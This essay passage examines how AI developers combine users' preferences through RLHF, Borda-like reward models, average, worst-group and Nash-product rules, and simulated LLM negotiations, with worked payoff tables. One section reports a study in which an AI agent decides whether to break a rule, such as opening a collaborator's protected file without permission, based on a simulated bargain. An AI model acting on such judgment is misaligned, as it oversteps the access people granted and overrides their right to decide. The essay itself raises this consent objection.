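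The people themselves still know who they are, however, and this matters if they can gain by exaggerating. Let regimes A to D be four versions of an assistant, and let the payoffs be the scores that two groups of users would honestly give them. If the developer picks the version with the highest average score, D wins with 8.5. But suppose the second group claims that D is worth −5 to it and B is worth 10. D's average falls to 5, B's rises to 8.5, and the developer picks B. A party behind Rawls's veil could not do this, because she wouldn't know which scores to exaggerate.

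### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers often ask people for comparisons instead of scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number, so that

chance that answer 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with a high average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

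If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, one reward model has to represent them all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the system follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". The survey adds that the standard method can behave like a Borda count, which ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

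A Borda count can give a different answer from the average. Suppose our two groups supply equally many comparisons, always pick the regime that gives them the higher payoff, and toss a coin when the payoffs are equal. Each regime then faces six contests, three in each group. B wins 4 of them, C wins 3.5, D wins 3 and A wins 1.5. The reward model ranks B first, although D has the highest average payoff. The comparisons show that the first group prefers D to B, but not that it gains 8 by getting D.

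Conitzer and colleagues made the general case for choosing these rules openly in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024). Researchers have since tried several, including Nash learning from human feedback. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains, this method looks for a way of answering that no other can consistently beat in head-to-head comparisons. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise the Nash product. With two groups of equal size, B, C and D all tie, so the method leaves the same three regimes as unanimity did.

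### Average, worst group and product

Three rules come up repeatedly. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives formulas for all of them. For groups with rewards u₁ to uₙ, they are:

- Average reward: choose the option with the highest (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.
- Worst-group reward: choose the option whose lowest reward is highest.
- Nash product: choose the option with the highest u₁ × … × uₙ, where each u measures a gain over what the group would get without an agreement.

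The next table applies them to the four regimes, assuming both groups get nothing if there is no agreement. The last column averages over people instead of groups, for a society with one person in the first group and nine in the second.

| Regime | Average of the two groups | Worst group | Nash product | Average per person (one and nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 35 | 5.2 |
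| C | 7 | 4 | 40 | 4.6 |
| D | 8.5 | 2 | 30 | 3.3 |

D has the highest average, B has the best result for its worst-off group, and C has the highest Nash product. None of the three rules depends on which group is which, so this kind of veil doesn't settle which rule to use.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities with a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, which doesn't use a veil of ignorance. The theorem assumes that each user's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, that society treats users symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every user is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of users' utilities. Someone who prefers B to D can still reject the assumption that society should judge risky prospects as a single rational person would. Rawls's objection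 to treating a society like one person also applies to that assumption.

When the rewards come from comparisons, the worst-group rule's choice can depend on where each group's scale starts. The formula for the reward model uses only the difference between two rewards, so we could add 10 to all of the second group's rewards and still predict the same choices. But the lowest rewards under A, B, C and D would then be 4, 7, 10 and 12, and the rule would pick D. The developer therefore has to decide where each group's scale starts, as well as how to compare the groups' units, which was also a problem in Binmore's model. Averaging avoids the problem of where scales start, because adding 10 to one group's rewards raises the average of every regime by 5 and the ranking stays the same.

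### Who counts as one party

In the last column of the table, the option with the highest average changes from D to B because we counted people instead of groups. The option with the highest Nash product also changes, from C when we multiply the payoffs of the two groups to B when we multiply the payoffs of all ten people. Only the worst-group rule picks B whether we count groups or people.

A developer can also change the result by dividing the groups more finely. Suppose we still count groups equally but split the second group into four age bands, each with the same scores as before. The averages across the five groups are 5.4 for B, 5.2 for C and 4.6 for D, so we would now choose B.

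Dividing people into finer groups can also change the worst-group rule's choice, if people in the same group differ. Suppose the nine people's score of 5 for B is an average, with six of them scoring it 6 and three scoring it 3. All nine score C at 4. If the nine count as one group, the rule chooses B. If the three count as a separate group, the lowest score under B is 3, so C beats B.

The finest division, which seems fairest, would make everyone a separate party. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that one person with a welfare of zero then brings both the minimum and the product down to zero, regardless of everyone else's welfare. If every option leaves at least one person at zero, both rules score all the options equally. Counting each person separately therefore works better with the average, although the average gives less weight to the worst off.

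Neuman asks whether a developer should weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise, historical exclusion or equal representation, and finds no neutral answer. A language with a million speakers may need more weight than its population share would give it for an assistant to serve its speakers at all, but a political party doesn't deserve more weight for splitting in two.

Some researchers count the AI system as a party. *GTAlign* (2025) defines social welfare as the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the language model's, so it is zero if either has zero welfare. This has the same form as the Nash product, but it balances an assistant against one user and doesn't settle disputes between users. Studies that train a system on the Nash product across groups of people are hard to find. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses the product only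 to measure results, alongside average welfare and the welfare of the worst-off users. It reports that, in simulated robot tasks with sparse and noisy feedback, dividing users into groups with similar preferences gave better results on these measures than pooling them all.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training began with *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which argues that no single reward model can align a system with people's preferences when those preferences are sufficiently diverse. The method fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest group reward. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, and it has the same form as the difference principle, applied to rewards instead of primary goods.

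In principle, this rule protects even a very small group, but such a group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate and the developer may be maximising the wrong thing for it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tried to correct this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by letting the groups share part of the reward model. If the majority and the minority both like short answers, for example, the majority's comparisons can help estimate how much the minority likes them.

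They tested the method on film reviews, school mathematics and dialogues with a single reply. For the reviews, a small language model continued each text from its opening words. The majority wanted concise reviews, while the minority gave 70 per cent of the weight to a positive tone and 30 per cent to conciseness. In mathematics, both groups gave 20 per cent of the weight to a correct answer. Beyond that, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score on these first two tasks for separate reward models (as in *MaxMin-RLHF*) and for partly shared ones.

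| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, the minority would score about 0.81 on reviews. So even the better method leaves a minority of 1 per cent well short of what the worst-group rule is meant to give it. On mathematics, sharing helps the smallest minorities but does slightly worse once the minority supplies 15 per cent of the data. The separate models also do worse at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, so the amount of data can't fully explain the results.

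Mukherjee and colleagues simulated both groups with scoring formulas instead of recruiting people, and they assumed that the developer knows which group each person belongs to. The experiment therefore shows how well the methods recover preferences that someone has already written down. With real people, a developer would first have to decide whether those who like cheerful reviews count as a group.

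*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) trained a small Google model to answer multiple-choice questions, using real populations' answers to the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and compared several ways of combining groups' rewards. The fairest results came from a compromise between the average and the worst-group rule, which adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has matched that group so far. Its overall match with the groups stayed competitive. The study acknowledges that agreement across groups may be relatively easy on these survey questions. Choosing from a list is also simpler than writing advice. A later study of adaptive weights, *APPA* (2026), evaluates a model by both the average and the lowest group score, which shows whether a group is badly served even when the average is good.

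### Simulating the bargain

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2025) proposes that an AI system should act on the agreement that the people affected would reach. These people know their own interests and are not behind a veil of ignorance. Each joins the agreement because it leaves her better off than her best alternative outside it.

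Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Levine and colleagues suggest treating the Nash product as a measure of how good the resulting agreement is. Since real systems have neither the information nor the time, they propose a set of shortcuts, which makes their contractualism "resource-rational". A system can ask the people concerned, simulate a negotiation between them, imagine what would happen if everybody acted on a proposed rule, or apply a rule that earlier agreements have already settled. It should choose the method with the highest expected value of

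Nash product − cost of using the method

Suppose the stored rule is to pay everyone equally. Applying it to our four regimes takes almost no effort and selects A, with a product of 16. Simulating a bargain selects C, with a product of 40. The simulation is worthwhile if the effort it takes, measured in the same units as the product, is less than 24.

But the threshold of 24 depends on the units. If we multiply all of the first person's payoffs by ten, C still has the highest product, but the products for A and C become 160 and 400, and the simulation is worthwhile at any cost below 240. The Nash solution avoids comparing people's units, but subtracting a cost makes that comparison necessary again. Levine and colleagues call the formula one of several possible ones, so this objection doesn't defeat the general idea of saving effort for difficult cases. However, a developer has to choose the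 scale before a system can use this version.

They tested the idea by prompting four language models. In one group of 240 cases, an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, for example by opening a research collaborator's protected file when it couldn't reach him to ask permission. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects.

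Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Models told to decide first which method the case required were in between on both accuracy and length. This last instruction helped the smallest model most.

However, Levine and colleagues decided the right answers themselves, using the solution that simulated bargaining is supposed to find. The near-perfect scores show that a model can follow this form of reasoning. To know whether it predicts what the collaborators would accept, we would need their own answers. Even an accurate prediction isn't consent, because the collaborator might have agreed to open the file if asked and still object that an AI agent decided this for him.

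### Language models as the parties

If a language model can simulate one negotiator, a developer might use several simulated negotiators to stand in for the parties behind a veil. Deck and colleagues have come closest to testing this so far, by repeating the income experiment with such agents. They gave the agents equal turns to speak, at most ten rounds of discussion by default, and winnings that existed only as a number in the prompt. The agents could choose only from the four principles.

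| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34) | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Google's Gemini models (33) | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models (33) | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English personas (34) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin personas (34) | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
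| Spanish personas (34) | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that the Gemini agents disagreed less than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students. But the only student groups that failed to agree were in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut the discussion short, and this explains part of the difference. Among groups that did agree, the agents were still more uniform, but by a smaller margin, with 29 of 30 Gemini groups choosing the guaranteed floor compared with 23 of 27 student groups.

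Several copies of one model with the same instructions are about as close as possible to Rawls's identical parties. Any one of them could choose for the others, so we would learn only the model's default choice from their agreement. The results for different models give some support to this view. The Gemini groups never chose the highest floor, but 14 of the 33 Chinese groups did when given the same choice. The Spanish groups fit less well, because their members started with more varied rankings and often failed to agree. A single family of models can evidently have different defaults depending on the language of the prompt.

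Deck and colleagues told all the agents to behave like college students, so their experiment doesn't show what agents without personas would do. No published study seems to have compared agents behind a veil with no persona, the same persona and conflicting personas. Neuman suggests a related comparison of models before and after they are trained to be helpful and inoffensive. If concern for the worst off appears only after that training, the agents are probably repeating what their developers rewarded.

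Giving the agents different personas would make them less alike, but somebody has to write the personas. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) had models play simple games about sharing money and found that they answered in line with the personas they were given. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) gives its negotiating agents opposed instructions, such as to minimise any form of risk or to embrace high-risk, high-reward strategies. Those two instructions describe Ruth and Tess almost exactly. Agents given them would disagree about B and D because their designer told them to, and the designer could widen or narrow the disagreement by changing a sentence.

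Such agents can still bargain in the technical sense, which requires only payoffs and a fallback. A program that reliably refuses any offer below 3 has both. Its bargain is evidence about people only to the extent that the persona represents them. Neuman distinguishes between copying a group's vocabulary, copying its average survey answers, and reproducing the trade-offs its members make. Only the last would justify relying on a simulated bargain, because the outcome depends on what each side would give up. He recommends testing personas whose traits suggest conflicting preferences, such as a poor conservative, because a model that relies on stereotypes will probably use only one trait.

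It is also unclear whether the agents influence one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built personas from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel answered surveys before and after discussing the issue. It tested whether agents change their views because of what other agents say or would change them anyway. It concludes that agents can look as if they are deliberating, or match a population's views, without being influenced by one another. The study had no veil, but the same test could also be used on agents behind one. If an agent reaches the group's decision equally often when it reasons alone, the group has not bargained.

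### Ruling options out

A developer could defend aggregation without claiming that any one rule is correct. The average, the worst-group rule and the Nash product all exclude A when B is available, as does any rule that never selects an option worse for everybody. Guaranteeing each group a score of at least 3 also excludes D. Removing bad options is useful even if several acceptable ones remain, and a company that has to apply a symmetrical rule can't just adopt the version it prefers.

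The rules may also agree more often than the four regimes suggest, since we chose those payoffs to make the rules disagree. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) models AI safety risks as two-player games, and the same three rules select the same outcome in 90 per cent of its scenarios. The exceptions all come from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In these scenarios, the total payoff is often equally high whether both players cooperate or only one gives way, while the other two rules select cooperation alone. This is encouraging for problems in which both sides can gain by cooperating, but disputes like the one over assisted dying may have no such outcome.

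When the rules disagree, the result depends on the developer's settings. With the same payoffs, a developer can get D by averaging over groups, B by averaging over people, and C by multiplying the groups' gains (the Nash product). If the first group could get 6 without an agreement, the Nash product also gives D. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers must specify this fallback for each party but usually leave it implicit. A user's fallback might be a rival assistant, the previous version of the same one, or no assistant, and these could lead to different agreements.

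Someone who wants a particular result can therefore look for settings that produce it. Deck and colleagues warn of a similar problem, which they call "translation hacking", in experiments with agents. LaCroix wants us to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

The developer could publish the groups, weights, scales and fallbacks and commit to them before collecting anyone's judgments. Critics could then challenge each setting, and the developer could not adjust the weights after seeing which regime wins. This would put the developer in something like the position of a party behind a veil. The veil would be rather thin, because a company whose best-paying customers all belong to one small group can predict, before seeing any scores, that counting groups equally will favour them.
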